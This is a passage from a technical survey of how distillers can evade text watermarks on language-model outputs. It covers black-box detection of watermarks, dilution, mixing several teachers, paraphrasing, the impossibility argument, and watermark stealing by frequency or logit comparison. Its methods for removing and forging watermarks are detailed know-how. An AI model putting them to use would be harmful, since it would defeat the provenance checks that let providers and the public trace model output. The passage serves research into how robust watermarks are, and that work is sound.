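A distiller without a detector can still test whether a model watermarks its text. Under a keyed watermark, the model's preference between two equally good words depends on the exact tokens before them. The distiller can ask the model to make the same arbitrary choice many times, first with the preceding tokens fixed and then with different tokens that mean the same thing. If the preference shifts with the wording in a way that the meaning cannot explain, the model probably has a watermark.

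Tests of this kind need only ordinary access to the model. Gloaguen (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, applied such tests to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no strong evidence of a watermark at the time. Those models are long out of date, and Anthropic, for one, now publishes a list of the models that mark their text. The tests remain useful for sources without such a list, such as an open model whose developer may have trained it on marked text.

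The result applies to the source as a whole. The distiller can drop everything from a marked model or keep everything from an unmarked one, but it cannot pick out the marked samples in a pool of unknown origin. Even a single model's logs may contain both marked and unmarked text. Anthropic is adding the watermark to its older models in waves, as New University reports, so their earlier answers have no watermark. Anthropic also warns that some of these models may not mark their text reliably under all settings.

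### Training a classifier

The distiller could also train its own detector. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, fine-tuned four language models to recognise whether a text carries a particular watermark, using 5,000 samples for each. The marked text came from GLM-4-9b-chat, the same teacher that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent. The Unigram scheme uses one fixed green list for all contexts.

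| Classifier | Unigram | KGW, N = 1 | KGW, N = 2 | KGW, N = 3 | SynthID-Text, N = 2 | SynthID-Text, N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2 | 92.9 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-2 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| T5 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| LLM2vec | 95.0 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 75.9 |

If a classifier has the same error rate on marked and unmarked text, filtering a half-marked pool leaves text whose marked share equals that error rate. With BERT, that share would be 7% for KGW at N = 1 and 37% at N = 2. Accuracy rose with text length for every watermark.

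A fixed green list is easy to recognise because it makes the same words more common everywhere, so a classifier only has to learn word frequencies. A longer window leaves the classifier, like a student model, with few examples for most prefixes. This explanation fits the results for KGW, but it does not explain why SynthID-Text, which also hashes a prefix, was so much easier to recognise than KGW at the same N. The paper describes N as the length of the prefix in one place, and if that is correct, its windows are one token longer than they appear.

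One possible reason is that the classifiers learned something other than the watermark. Yi and colleagues do not say where their unmarked samples came from. If people or another model wrote some of them, a classifier could score well by recognising the teacher's style, and it would then discard all of the teacher's text, marked or not. The distorting version of SynthID-Text can also make text more repetitive, which a classifier could detect without learning the keyed pattern.

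The paper's results on edited text add to the doubt. The reported accuracy on KGW text at N = 2 was 96% after random token substitution, but no classifier had exceeded 77.5% on that watermark without edits. Random edits weaken a keyed pattern, so they should make it harder to recognise. Either the two tests used different material or the classifier was relying on other features of the text.

A distiller would also have trouble finding examples to train the classifier. To learn only the watermark, the classifier needs marked and unmarked text from the same model on the same kinds of prompts. A distiller with plenty of unmarked text from the teacher could train the student on it directly. The classifier is useful only if the distiller has a few thousand unmarked samples, perhaps from older logs, and wants to find more in a larger mixed pool.

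### Choosing text with few word choices

Text in which the next word is nearly certain carries little of the watermark, so a distiller can select such text without a detector. Code is one example, although Anthropic notes that comments leave some freedom in wording. Cybernews reports that OpenAI's detector finds its watermark much less often in mathematics and recipes than in other text.

The watermark is much weaker even when the model is only nearly certain of the next token. With KGW at γ = 0.5 and δ = 3, the settings that Pan and colleagues used, a model that spreads its probability evenly over many tokens picks a green one about 95% of the time, 45 points above the 50% expected without a watermark. If one token has a probability of 99%, the excess averages less than 5 points over all possible keys, and the provider would need about 100 times as many such tokens to reach the same z-score.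 At 99.9%, the excess is about half a point.

But this selection leaves out much of what a distiller wants from a chat model, such as explanations, advice and a good writing style. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-7b improved much more on MTBench's open-ended tasks than on ARC's multiple-choice questions. A student trained only on code and short factual answers would probably miss much of that gain.

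A technical subject does not guarantee a weak watermark either. The equations in a mathematical reasoning trace are fixed, but the phrasing of each step, when to check a result and what to try next can all vary. In the *TextSeal* experiments, students trained on such traces inherited all three watermarks tested. The distiller could keep only the equations and final answers, but it would lose most of the reasoning it collected the traces for.

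### Diluting the marked text

A distiller that cannot tell which samples are marked can still dilute them with unmarked text. After a given prefix, the student learns roughly the average of the next-token frequencies in its training data. If marked text makes up a share ρ of the data, the student's excess of green tokens should be about ρ times as large as with fully marked data. The z-score falls by the same factor, so the provider needs 1/ρ² times as much text to reach the same score. With Llama-7b and KGW at n = 2, about 1,400 tokens are enough for a z-score of 4 when all the data is marked. By this rule, the provider would need about 5,600 tokens when half the data is marked, 140,000 at 10% and 14 million at 1%.

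Experiments by Sander and colleagues in 2024 allow a rough check of the rule at a low share of marked data. With fully marked data and n = 3, their student's text gave a z-score of about 6.4 for 30,000 tokens. From this, the rule predicts about 2.8 for 600,000 tokens from a student with 10% marked data. They measured more than 4.2 in a test that assumed the provider did not know the training prompts. The two tests may differ in other ways, but some of the gap probably comes from their filter, which scores only tokens whose prefix appears in marked text from the teacher.

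Dilution works much less well against a provider that knows the training prompts, even when only 1% of the training data is marked. The provider can repeat the prompts whose answers were marked, which tests the student in contexts where it learned nearly everything from the teacher. The unmarked data mostly concerns other contexts, so it does little to hide the watermark in these.

For the same reason, the added text has to resemble the marked text. When Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English data, it showed the watermark far more strongly in English than in other languages. Adding a lot of French text would lower the marked share of the training data, but the English prefixes would still come mostly from the teacher. The distiller therefore needs unmarked text of the same kind and quality as the teacher's answers, and a distiller with plenty of that text would have little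 reason to copy the teacher.

### Mixing several teachers

A distiller can get around this shortage by collecting answers from several providers, each with its own key. Text with one provider's watermark is almost the same as unmarked text to any other provider. Pan and colleagues tested two such mixtures, with 100,000 samples from each teacher. The table gives the results for blocks of 10,000 tokens at n = 2, with z-scores calculated from the p-values.

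| Mixture | Detector | p-value with one teacher | p-value with the mixture | z-score with one teacher | z-score with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW with opposed keys | First key | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.28 | 10.9 | 0.6 |
| KGW with opposed keys | Second key | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.72 | 10.9 | −0.6 |
| KGW and SynthID-Text | KGW | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| KGW and SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.003 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

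With opposed keys, every token that is green for one teacher is red for the other. The student learns equal and opposite biases, which cancel out. For the same reason, the two detectors' z-scores mirror each other.

Pan and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, and it would not arise by chance. Providers choose their keys independently and in secret, so being on one provider's green list doesn't change a token's chance of being on another's, and the two biases agree about as often as they conflict. To create an opposed watermark on purpose, a distiller would first have to estimate the provider's rule.

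The mixture of KGW and SynthID-Text is closer to what a distiller would find in practice. Detection is weaker with this mixture, mostly because each teacher supplied only half of the training data. Dilution alone should halve each z-score, to 5.5 for KGW and 3.2 for SynthID-Text, and the measured scores were 5.7 and 2.7. Pan and colleagues interpret the weaker detection as a collision in which the watermarks counteract each other, but there is no sign of this in the KGW score, and the remaining difference for SynthID-Text could be interference or noise. With 40,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the z-scores would double, and the KGW provider would have about as strong a result as with a single teacher.

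In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues increased the number of teachers while keeping the total amount of data constant. All the teachers used KGW with random keys. Detection became harder with each added teacher, but the student's MTBench score remained stable. They conclude that a distiller can make its student untraceable by mixing enough sources.

That holds for a provider with a fixed amount of text. With ten equal teachers, each provider's z-score should fall to a tenth, and each would need about 140,000 tokens at n = 2 to reach a z-score of 4. At the answer lengths in Sander and colleagues' tests, this takes roughly a thousand queries, which a provider can easily run. But at n = 3, each provider would need about 16 million tokens and over 100,000 queries, which the distiller might notice or block.

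The stable MTBench score is weak evidence about real mixtures, because all the teachers Pan and colleagues mixed were the same model, GLM-4-9b-chat, with different watermarks. The quality of the answers therefore never changed. A real distiller would have to find several models about as good as the one it wants to copy, and adding weaker ones could make the student less capable. Using several models would also give more companies a reason to test the student.

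Those companies could recover part of the loss by combining their results. If ten providers test the same student with independent keys, they can add their z-scores and divide by √10. For 10,000 tokens at n = 2, each would have a z-score of about 1.1, but the combined score would be about 3.5. They would need about 14,000 tokens to reach a combined score of 4, a tenth of what each would need alone. The result would show that the student trained on text from at least one of them, but to find out which, each provider would still have to collect enough text for its own test.

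## Paraphrasing the teacher's outputs without knowing the rule

A distiller that wants only one teacher's answers can't mix several teachers, but it can use untargeted paraphrasing, in which another language model rewords every answer before the student trains on it.

### Why rewriting weakens the watermark

A token counts as evidence of the watermark only if it is on the green list selected by its prefix. Suppose the window size is 3 and the teacher wrote "the results clearly show". The prefix "results clearly" selects a green list, and "show" is on it. If the paraphraser writes "the findings clearly show", "show" is still there, but its prefix is now "findings clearly", which selects an unrelated list, so "show" is no more likely to be green than any other word.

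As a simple estimate, if each token survives rewriting with probability q, independently of the others, a window of n tokens survives with probability qⁿ. If 60% of tokens survive, 36% of windows do at n = 2, 22% at n = 3 and 8% at n = 5. Broken windows contain green tokens only at the normal rate, so the excess of green tokens in the training text falls to the same fraction. If the student's excess falls in proportion, the provider needs about 8 times as much text to detect the watermark at n = 2, 21 times as much at n = 3 and 165 times as much at n = 5.

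Tokens do not survive independently, because a paraphraser copies names, technical terms and stock phrases whole. Long windows therefore survive more often than qⁿ suggests. But these phrases carry little of the watermark, because the teacher had little choice of wording in them, and the paraphraser mostly changes wording that the teacher chose freely. With MinHash at n = 3, only one of the two prefix tokens determines the green list, so the other can often change without affecting the list.

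### What the DIPPER paraphraser leaves behind

Pan and colleagues rewrote the training answers with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model built by Krishna and colleagues in 2023, and trained new students on the result. For Llama-7b and KGW at n = 2, paraphrasing raised the p-value for 10,000 tokens from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 2 × 10⁻³, which would give a provider only moderate evidence. With 30,000 tokens, the p-value fell to 1 × 10⁻⁷. Paraphrasing had cut the student's excess of green tokens from about 5.4 percentage points to 1.5, so the provider would need about 18,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, instead of 1,400.

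The table gives z-scores calculated from the p-values for both students, before and after rewriting.

| Watermark and tokens tested | Llama-7b, original answers | Llama-7b, rewritten | Llama-3.2-1b, original answers | Llama-3.2-1b, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, n = 1, 3,000 tokens | 19.1 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 4.8 |
| KGW, n = 2, 30,000 tokens | 18.8 | 5.2 | 29.4 | 5.4 |
| KGW, n = 3, 1 million tokens | 9.9 | −1.1 | 19.8 | 3.7 |
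| SynthID-Text, n = 2, 30,000 tokens | 11.0 | 2.2 | 20.7 | 4.5 |

These figures do not follow the qⁿ estimate. In Llama-3.2-1b, 22% of the KGW z-score remained at n = 1. If tokens survived independently, about 5% would remain at n = 2 and 1% at n = 3, but the measured shares were 18% and 19%. The likely reason is that paraphrasing leaves some phrases intact. This would matter more for a student than for a single text, because a student learns the watermark best after common prefixes, many of which are part of common phrases.

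A longer window therefore did not make rewriting much more effective on that student. The trace at n = 3 disappeared in Llama-7b, but it was weak to begin with. Even if a fifth of it had remained, the z-score over a million tokens would have been only about 2.

The SynthID-Text results at the other window sizes must be compared with the unmarked baseline. At n = 1, rewriting again left about a fifth of the trace in Llama-7b. The p-value for 3,000 tokens rose from 1 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.8, which alone would suggest complete removal, but the unmarked baseline for this key was 0.999. After rewriting, the student still scored about 2.2 standard deviations above that baseline, compared with 10.4 before. At n = 3, rewriting removed the watermark from Llama-3.2-1b completely. The p-value for a million tokens rose from 2 × 10⁻³² to 0.997, slightly above the baseline of 0.987.

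### A fixed green list survives better

Yi and colleagues compared DIPPER with two other paraphrasers, Pegasus and Parrot. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for one epoch on 32,000 answers from the teacher that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives median p-values for single outputs of at most 512 tokens, which the students generated as continuations of web text.

| Watermark | Student before training | Original answers | DIPPER | Pegasus | Parrot |
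|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0.13 | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| KGW, N = 1 | 0.59 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.008 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KGW, N = 2 | 0.50 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| SynthID-Text, N = 2 | 0.30 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Under Unigram's fixed green list, each surviving word keeps its colour even if the paraphraser changes the words around it. The provider could still detect the watermark in one reply from the student after any of the three paraphrasers. DIPPER left about 60% of the z-score and Parrot nearly 90%. The traces were even stronger when the students answered questions instead, with p-values between 7 × 10⁻²² and 5 × 10⁻³⁵ after paraphrasing. The Unigram test gives slightly inflated scores on this material, as the untrained student's p-value of 0.13 shows, but that accounts for only a small part of the effect.

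The KGW students show much weaker signs of the watermark, but partly because each test used so little text. At N = 2, the p-value of 0.14 after DIPPER corresponds to a z-score of about 1.1. If this reflects a real watermark signal, the provider could reach a z-score of 4 by pooling about 14 outputs.

Pan and colleagues treat Unigram as KGW with n = 1, yet in their experiments DIPPER cut the z-score at that setting to 22% of its original value. DIPPER has separate controls for how many words it changes and how much it reorders the text, so the two groups may have run it at different strengths. No paraphraser was best against every watermark, and Parrot left the strongest trace of Unigram but the weakest trace of SynthID-Text.

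### What the student loses

Students gained much less from distillation when DIPPER had rewritten the teacher's answers. Pan and colleagues found that rewriting lowered Llama-7b's scores on MTBench, the benchmark of open-ended tasks, by 15% to 32%. The loss is larger as a share of the gain from distillation, because Llama-7b already scored 2.64 before training on the teacher's answers. With KGW at n = 2, the original answers raised the score to 3.99 and the rewritten ones to 3.40, so the student kept 56% of the gain. That was the best of the six settings, and in the worst, SynthID-Text at n = 3, the student kept 16%.

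Training on the rewritten answers lowered Llama-3.2-1b's MTBench score from 2.78 before distillation to between 1.28 and 1.87. MTBench includes mathematics and coding, where one changed number or variable name can spoil an answer, and a paraphraser that changes words for variety can easily make such errors.

Multiple-choice scores fell less. Llama-7b kept more than half of its gain on TruthfulQA in every setting. On ARC, its score fell by 2.5% to 19% in five settings and rose by 1% in the sixth. These tests depend more on the student's knowledge than on its writing.

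Yi and colleagues' student models show a similar loss on ARC. Averaged over all six watermark settings, training on the original answers raised the score from 31.2% to 33.6%, while training on paraphrased answers raised it to 32.6% or 32.7%, depending on the paraphraser. Paraphrasing therefore preserved about 60% of a small gain. Their mathematics test is of little use for judging paraphrasing, because no student scored above 6%.

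### Rewriting reasoning traces with a newer model

DIPPER, Pegasus and Parrot are specialised paraphrasers that predate most of today's chat models. In 2026, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a general-purpose Qwen model and got a very different result for quality.

The researchers used a paraphraser to rewrite the reasoning in mathematical traces, with mild, moderate or aggressive instructions, and left the final answers unchanged. A filter then removed unfinished traces, repetitive traces and traces with wrong answers. For each strength and window size, the researchers trained 20 students, each on text with a different watermark key. Students trained on the rewritten traces averaged more than 77% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals.

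The next table shows the percentage of students that four tests detected at n = 3, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The first two, the usual token count and the researchers' own weight-change test, use only the student's text. The last two need the student's weights and use reading mode, one on the teacher's original traces and the other on the rewritten traces the student trained on.

| Rewriting | Token test on student's text | Weight-change test on student's text | Reading mode, original traces | Reading mode, rewritten traces |
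|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 15 | 15 | 55 | 100 |
| Aggressive | 5 | 15 | 5 | 55 |

A rate of 15% is three of the 20 students, and chance alone would produce one. Moderate rewriting therefore defeated both of the tests that a provider could run on a commercial rival. The results at n = 2 and n = 4 were similar, except that at n = 2 the weight-change test still detected a third of the students after moderate rewriting.

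The last column shows that some of the watermark survived the rewriting and passed into the student's weights. A provider would not normally have the rewritten traces, so it could not detect this. If it guessed which paraphraser the distiller used, it could rewrite its own watermarked traces with the same model and test the student on those, but it would still need the student's weights.

The gain in accuracy does not show that paraphrasing is harmless to students in general. The students were Qwen models, like the paraphraser, and may learn more easily from a related model's text. The paraphraser may also have corrected or clarified the teacher's reasoning, so that the student learned partly from the paraphraser. Training another student on the paraphraser's own solutions to the same problems would help separate these explanations. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well because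 a program can check each final answer and discard the failures, a check that isn't available when a distiller rewrites advice or essays.

A reasoning trace can end in a correct answer and still be poor training material. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied rewriting by the provider instead of the distiller. They told a model to make reasoning traces less useful for training. The teacher's answers stayed as accurate or became more so, but the accuracy of students trained on the rewritten traces fell by up to 61.3%. A distiller's paraphraser would not aim for this, but if it happened, checking the final answers would not reveal it.

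### How well current models rewrite

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared several ways of rewriting marked passages. They measured both watermark removal and text quality, but did not train students. One method asks a language model to rewrite the whole passage. Another, self-information rewriting (SIRA), uses a second model to find the places where the wording is hard to predict, then rewrites mainly those, because the watermark is strongest there. A third method makes many small changes and keeps those that preserve quality.

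The table gives averages over passages from three models. "Removed" is the percentage of initially detected passages that the detector no longer flagged. "Removed, good quality" is the percentage of all passages that lost the watermark and scored at least 3 out of 5 from a model that grades text.

| Method | KGW, removed | KGW, removed, good quality | SynthID-Text, removed | SynthID-Text, removed, good quality |
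|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 80 | 65 | 78 | 65 |
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 79 | 69 | 89 | 82 |
| SIRA | 87 | 53 | 86 | 57 |
| Search with quality checks | 68 | 33 | 85 | 44 |

Plain rewriting gave the best combination of watermark removal and text quality for both watermarks. SIRA removed the KGW watermark more often but reduced quality more. Li and colleagues tested the non-distorting version of SynthID-Text and found that an ordinary instruction to a general model worked better than DIPPER.

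A rewritten passage can escape detection and still carry part of the watermark. Suppose a 400-token answer has 65% green tokens instead of the normal 50%, for a z-score of 6. If rewriting leaves 28% of the excess, as DIPPER did for Llama-7b at n = 2, the share falls to about 54% and the z-score to 1.7, too low for a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate to flag. But a distiller with 100,000 such answers would train on 40 million tokens with a small, consistent excess, and the student could learn it. High removal rates on single passages therefore do not show that a student will be free of the watermark.

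Paraphrasing the outputs repeatedly seems to help remove the watermark, but each round adds less. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B rewrote passages from a model that had learned to produce the KGW watermark. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector still found the watermark in 25% of the passages after one round and in 12% after three. Errors from each round also carry over into the next.

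Fernandez and colleagues had Llama models of different sizes rewrite short Python functions, then checked whether the functions still passed their tests. At a temperature of 1, the model with one billion parameters kept 59% of the functions working, the three-billion model 81%, and the eight-billion and 70-billion models 92% each. At a temperature of 1.4, which produces more varied wording, the eight-billion model fell to 71%, but the 70-billion model only fell to 90%. A distiller that wants heavy rewriting without broken code therefore needs a large model, or tests that let it discard the failures. The paraphraser in these experiments also added its own watermark, so a distiller's results might be slightly better.

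Errors in prose are harder to find. In the researchers' example, a three-billion-parameter Llama model rewrites a scene from *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge's pun on "gravy" and "grave" becomes a remark about gristle and flesh, and the crumb of cheese disappears from his list of possible causes of the ghost. The rewritten scene still scores 0.90 out of 1 for similarity. A distiller that relied on these scores to check 200,000 answers would miss such losses.

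Paraphrasing long texts in one pass causes further losses. When the same model rewrote 4,000-token excerpts from Dickens this way, it shortened them to 70% of their length, in effect summarising them. The result was 86% of the original length when the model worked in 500-token chunks, with the chunks it had already rewritten in its context. Reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens, so a distiller that rewrites them in one pass may lose some of the steps the student is meant to learn.

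### The paraphraser as a second teacher

A paraphraser that keeps the content of difficult answers must understand them, so it has to be a strong model itself. A distiller that already has a strong model without a watermark could train the student on that model's answers instead of the teacher's. This limits the distiller less when restating a solution is much easier than finding one. For example, a model may be able to reword a correct proof clearly without being able to find it. The difference in difficulty is probably smaller for advice or essays, where much of the quality depends on the choice of points and their wording.

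A paraphraser can also replace one watermark with another. If the distiller uses a commercial model that watermarks its output, every rewritten answer carries that model's watermark, and the company that runs it can test the student for it. The new watermark can be very strong. When Fernandez and colleagues rewrote the 4,000-token excerpts in chunks with a watermarked model, the average p-value for detecting the new watermark was about 10⁻¹⁹⁸. If the paraphraser and the teacher use the same key, perhaps because one provider runs both, rewriting renews the teacher's watermark.

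This risk is smaller for text that leaves the paraphraser few choices. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote code, the median p-value for its own watermark was about 0.4, so detection was no better than chance. A distiller can also avoid the risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as long as that model has not inherited a watermark from its training data.

### The impossibility argument

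Better paraphrasers raise the question of whether any text watermark could withstand them. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that under certain assumptions none can. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly reducing the quality of the text. Their proof rests on two assumptions about what the attacker can do:

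1. It can judge quality, meaning that it can tell whether a changed text is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
2. It can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a feasible number of such changes can lead from any good response to almost any other.

The attacker starts with the marked text and makes a random change, such as replacing a few words. If the quality drops, the attacker undoes the change, and either way then tries another. After enough steps, the text is almost a random draw from all good responses to the prompt and hardly depends on the original. None of the steps used the key, so the detector flags the final text about as often as it flags unmarked text, which must be rare for the detector to be usable.

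The argument covers any watermarking scheme, even one the attacker knows nothing about. The attacker also doesn't need to be able to write equally good responses from scratch, since judging a text may be easier than writing one. The argument is weakest in its second assumption. If good responses to a prompt form separate groups, and the attacker can't move between groups without producing bad text along the way, the attacker may never get far from the original. This may happen with a short program that has only one sensible structure.

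In practice, searches of this kind have been less effective than the theory allows. Li and colleagues tested one such search, which included quality checks. It removed SynthID-Text from 85% of the detected passages, but only 44% of all passages both lost the watermark and received an acceptable quality score. A limited number of steps and an imperfect judge of quality could both explain the gap between theory and practice.

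If the argument's assumptions hold for the answers a provider sells, the provider cannot count on a text watermark to survive every possible rewriting of them. One pass through a paraphraser may still not be enough to remove the watermark from training data, since DIPPER left traces in Pan and colleagues' students. The proof also concerns detection in a single text, whereas a student learns from many thousands. If rewriting left 5% of the excess in each answer, no single answer would look marked, but the student might inherit about 5% of the usual trace. The provider would then need 400 times as much text to detect it. For Llama-7b and KGW at n = 2, that would be about 560,000 tokens, which a provider could still collect.

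A distiller also wants more than acceptable quality from each answer, but the random changes preserve only what the quality check measures. If the check tests only whether the final answer is correct, the teacher's explanation may gradually turn into one that still passes but is less instructive. With such a check, the distiller could also do without the teacher by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training on the correct attempts. A stricter check would preserve more of the teacher's explanation but rule out more of the rewordings that could remove the watermark.

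## Learning the watermark's rule from the teacher's outputs

Ordinary paraphrasing removes the watermark only where it happens to change the right words. Targeted paraphrasing and watermark neutralization both need an estimate of the watermark's rule. Watermark stealing produces this estimate from the teacher's answers, which show the effects of the secret key. A distiller may have hundreds of thousands of these answers. Someone with a stolen rule can also forge the watermark, and many studies measure how well a rule was learned by how often forgeries made with it pass the detector.

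### Why averaging exposes the rule

With a window size of 2, the teacher uses the same green list every time the previous token is "the", whatever the topic. The next word may be "reaction" in a chemistry answer and "station" in a travel answer. If the distiller averages over many occurrences of "the", these differences largely cancel out and the bias towards green tokens remains.

Learning the rule can take few examples. Suppose ten words are equally likely after some prefix before watermarking, and five of them are green. With KGW at δ = 3, each green word appears about 19% of the time and each red word about 1%. After 50 occurrences of the prefix, the distiller should have seen each green word nine or ten times and each red word once or not at all.

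Some words are naturally more common than others, so the distiller also needs to know how often each would appear without the watermark. Some methods get this baseline from ordinary text, while others use the student model from before it trained on the teacher's answers.

### Comparing marked text with ordinary text

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, introduced the first automated stealing method. They count how often each token follows each combination of up to three preceding tokens, once in the teacher's text and once in ordinary text. The score for a token after a given prefix depends on the ratio of the two frequencies:

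ratio = frequency in marked text / frequency in ordinary text

score = ½ × min(ratio, 2) if the ratio is at least 1, otherwise 0

A token that is at least twice as common in marked text gets the top score of 1. This cap limits the influence of rare tokens with extreme ratios. A token that is only 1% more common in marked text already gets 0.505, so small random differences can look like moderate evidence. The method sets the score to zero where it has very few examples.

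Most combinations of three tokens are too rare to count reliably. Jovanović and colleagues mainly targeted SelfHash, a KGW variant in which the green list depends on the candidate token and on whichever token in the window has the lowest hash value. Counts for one preceding token are therefore often as informative as counts for all three, and they are based on many more examples. The attack guesses which preceding token matters and adds its score at half weight, along with a score for the candidate token's overall frequency at quarter weight. Without these additions, the success rate of the forgeries fell from around 80% to below 50%.

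The attacker must know the scheme and all its settings except the key, but does not need a detector, the teacher's probabilities or the teacher's tokenizer. The ordinary text can come from the teacher before its provider switched on the watermark, or from another model that answers the same prompts. Both sources worked about equally well.

The researchers collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. Forging success levelled off at around 10,000 answers. Across Unigram and four KGW variants, between 54% and 97% of the forged texts were of good quality and were identified as watermarked by a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

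### Testing colours and solving for the green list

A distiller that only counts words has to wait for informative examples to appear. Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions*, query the teacher directly instead. According to Li and colleagues, the method sends prompts that test a few candidate words and infers each word's colour from how often the teacher picks it. The attacker can test exactly the words it needs to know about, but has to send more queries for each new text it edits.

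In Li and colleagues' tests, this took 24 to 27 minutes per text. At that speed, processing 200,000 training answers one at a time would take more than nine years on the same hardware. De-Mark, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, also queries the teacher about particular tokens. It took about seven minutes per text and used the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

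Zhaoxi Zhang and colleagues applied mixed integer programming to green lists in 2024. The technique solves optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and here it needs only collected text. Each token gets an unknown that is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. A solver searches for the assignment that best separates marked texts from ordinary ones. This suits a fixed green list, which has only one unknown per token. If every prefix has its own list, the number of unknowns grows with the number of prefixes.

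### Comparing the student before and after training

Pan and colleagues use something that only the distiller has, which is two versions of the student whose probabilities it can read in full. They run the original and the trained student over the training answers. Wherever a given prefix occurs, they record how likely each model thinks every possible next token is, and then they average these predictions over all occurrences. The score d has the same form as the counting score:

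d = ½ × min(2, after / before) if "after" is larger than "before", otherwise 0

Here "before" and "after" are a token's average probabilities in the original student and the trained student. Each time the prefix occurs, both models give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, whereas counting records only the one token the teacher wrote.

In a made-up example, the prefix is "the", and two of the four possible next words, "first" and "last", are green. The distiller has two contexts, "They watched the" and "We caught the".

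| Next word | "They watched the", before | "They watched the", after | "We caught the", before | "We caught the", after | Average, before | Average, after | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| first | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| next | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| last | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

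Training has also taught the student that "best" fits well after "watched" and "next" after "caught". In the first context alone, "best" would look like a favoured word, because its probability rose from 30% to 34%. Averaging across contexts cancels out the changes to "best" and "next" that come from content, so only the green words show a gain.

The distiller does not know the window size, so Pan and colleagues calculate d for no prefix, for the last token and for the last two tokens, and add the results:

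D = d(token) + w₁ × d(token after the last token) + w₂ × d(token after the last two tokens)

The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how common the prefix is in the training data. A prefix that makes up no more than 0.005% of the data gets a weight of 0. Above that threshold, the weight is

w = (log f / log f_max)^(−0.3)

where f is the prefix's frequency and f_max is the frequency of the most common prefix of the same length. If the most common prefix makes up 5% of the data, its weight is 1, and a prefix just above the threshold has a weight of about 0.7. In the example, suppose that "the" is the most common prefix, that "watched the" is too rare to count, and that "first" has not become more common overall. Then D for "first" is 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 0, or 0.6.

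If the teacher's true window size is 2, the term with no prefix averages over thousands of unrelated green lists, so the watermark mostly disappears from it. The term for the last token captures the rule. The term for the last two tokens also captures it, because "watched the" and "caught the" both use the green list for "the", but it has fewer examples to learn from. The sum therefore contains the rule even if the distiller knows neither the window size nor the scheme. The calculation assumes only that the watermark's preferences depend on the last few tokens.

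D covers windows of up to three tokens, so it would largely miss a rule that hashes the three preceding tokens. The *TextSeal* experiments showed that students can inherit such a rule, and a student that did would keep a trace that the distiller has not estimated.

The comparison uses the 200,000 answers already collected for training, so it needs no further queries. It took 3.6 hours on eight Nvidia H800 processors, including about an hour to train the student, which the distiller would do anyway.

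*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapts this comparison to forge watermarks. Instead of dividing probabilities, it subtracts the student's average logits before training from its average logits after training. Subtraction suits KGW because KGW adds the same δ to a green token's logit in every context, whereas the effect on the token's probability depends on the other candidates. Subtraction also shows how strongly the watermark disfavours a token, whereas d is 0 for every disfavoured token.

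### Evidence that content cancels out

Pan and colleagues checked the averaging idea on 1,000 different text segments ending in "the", with n = 2. They measured two shifts in the student's next-token predictions. The knowledge shift is the change caused by training on unmarked answers. The watermark shift is the difference between the predictions of a student trained on marked answers and those of one trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher and prompts. Watermark shifts were very similar across segments, while knowledge shifts varied widely.

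"The" is a favourable case because it appears in texts on every subject. Some of what a student learns from a teacher does not depend on the subject. If the teacher often writes "important" after "it's", the student will learn this habit in nearly every context, and d will count it as part of the watermark. The experiment could separate such habits from the watermark because it included a student trained on unmarked answers. A distiller with only marked answers can't separate them, so its estimate of the rule will include some of the teacher's style.

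When Jovanović and colleagues used another model's text as the baseline, their scores mixed the watermark with differences in style. Yet their forgeries worked about as well as when the marked and ordinary text came from the same model, which suggests that this mixing may not matter much.

### Learning from fewer answers

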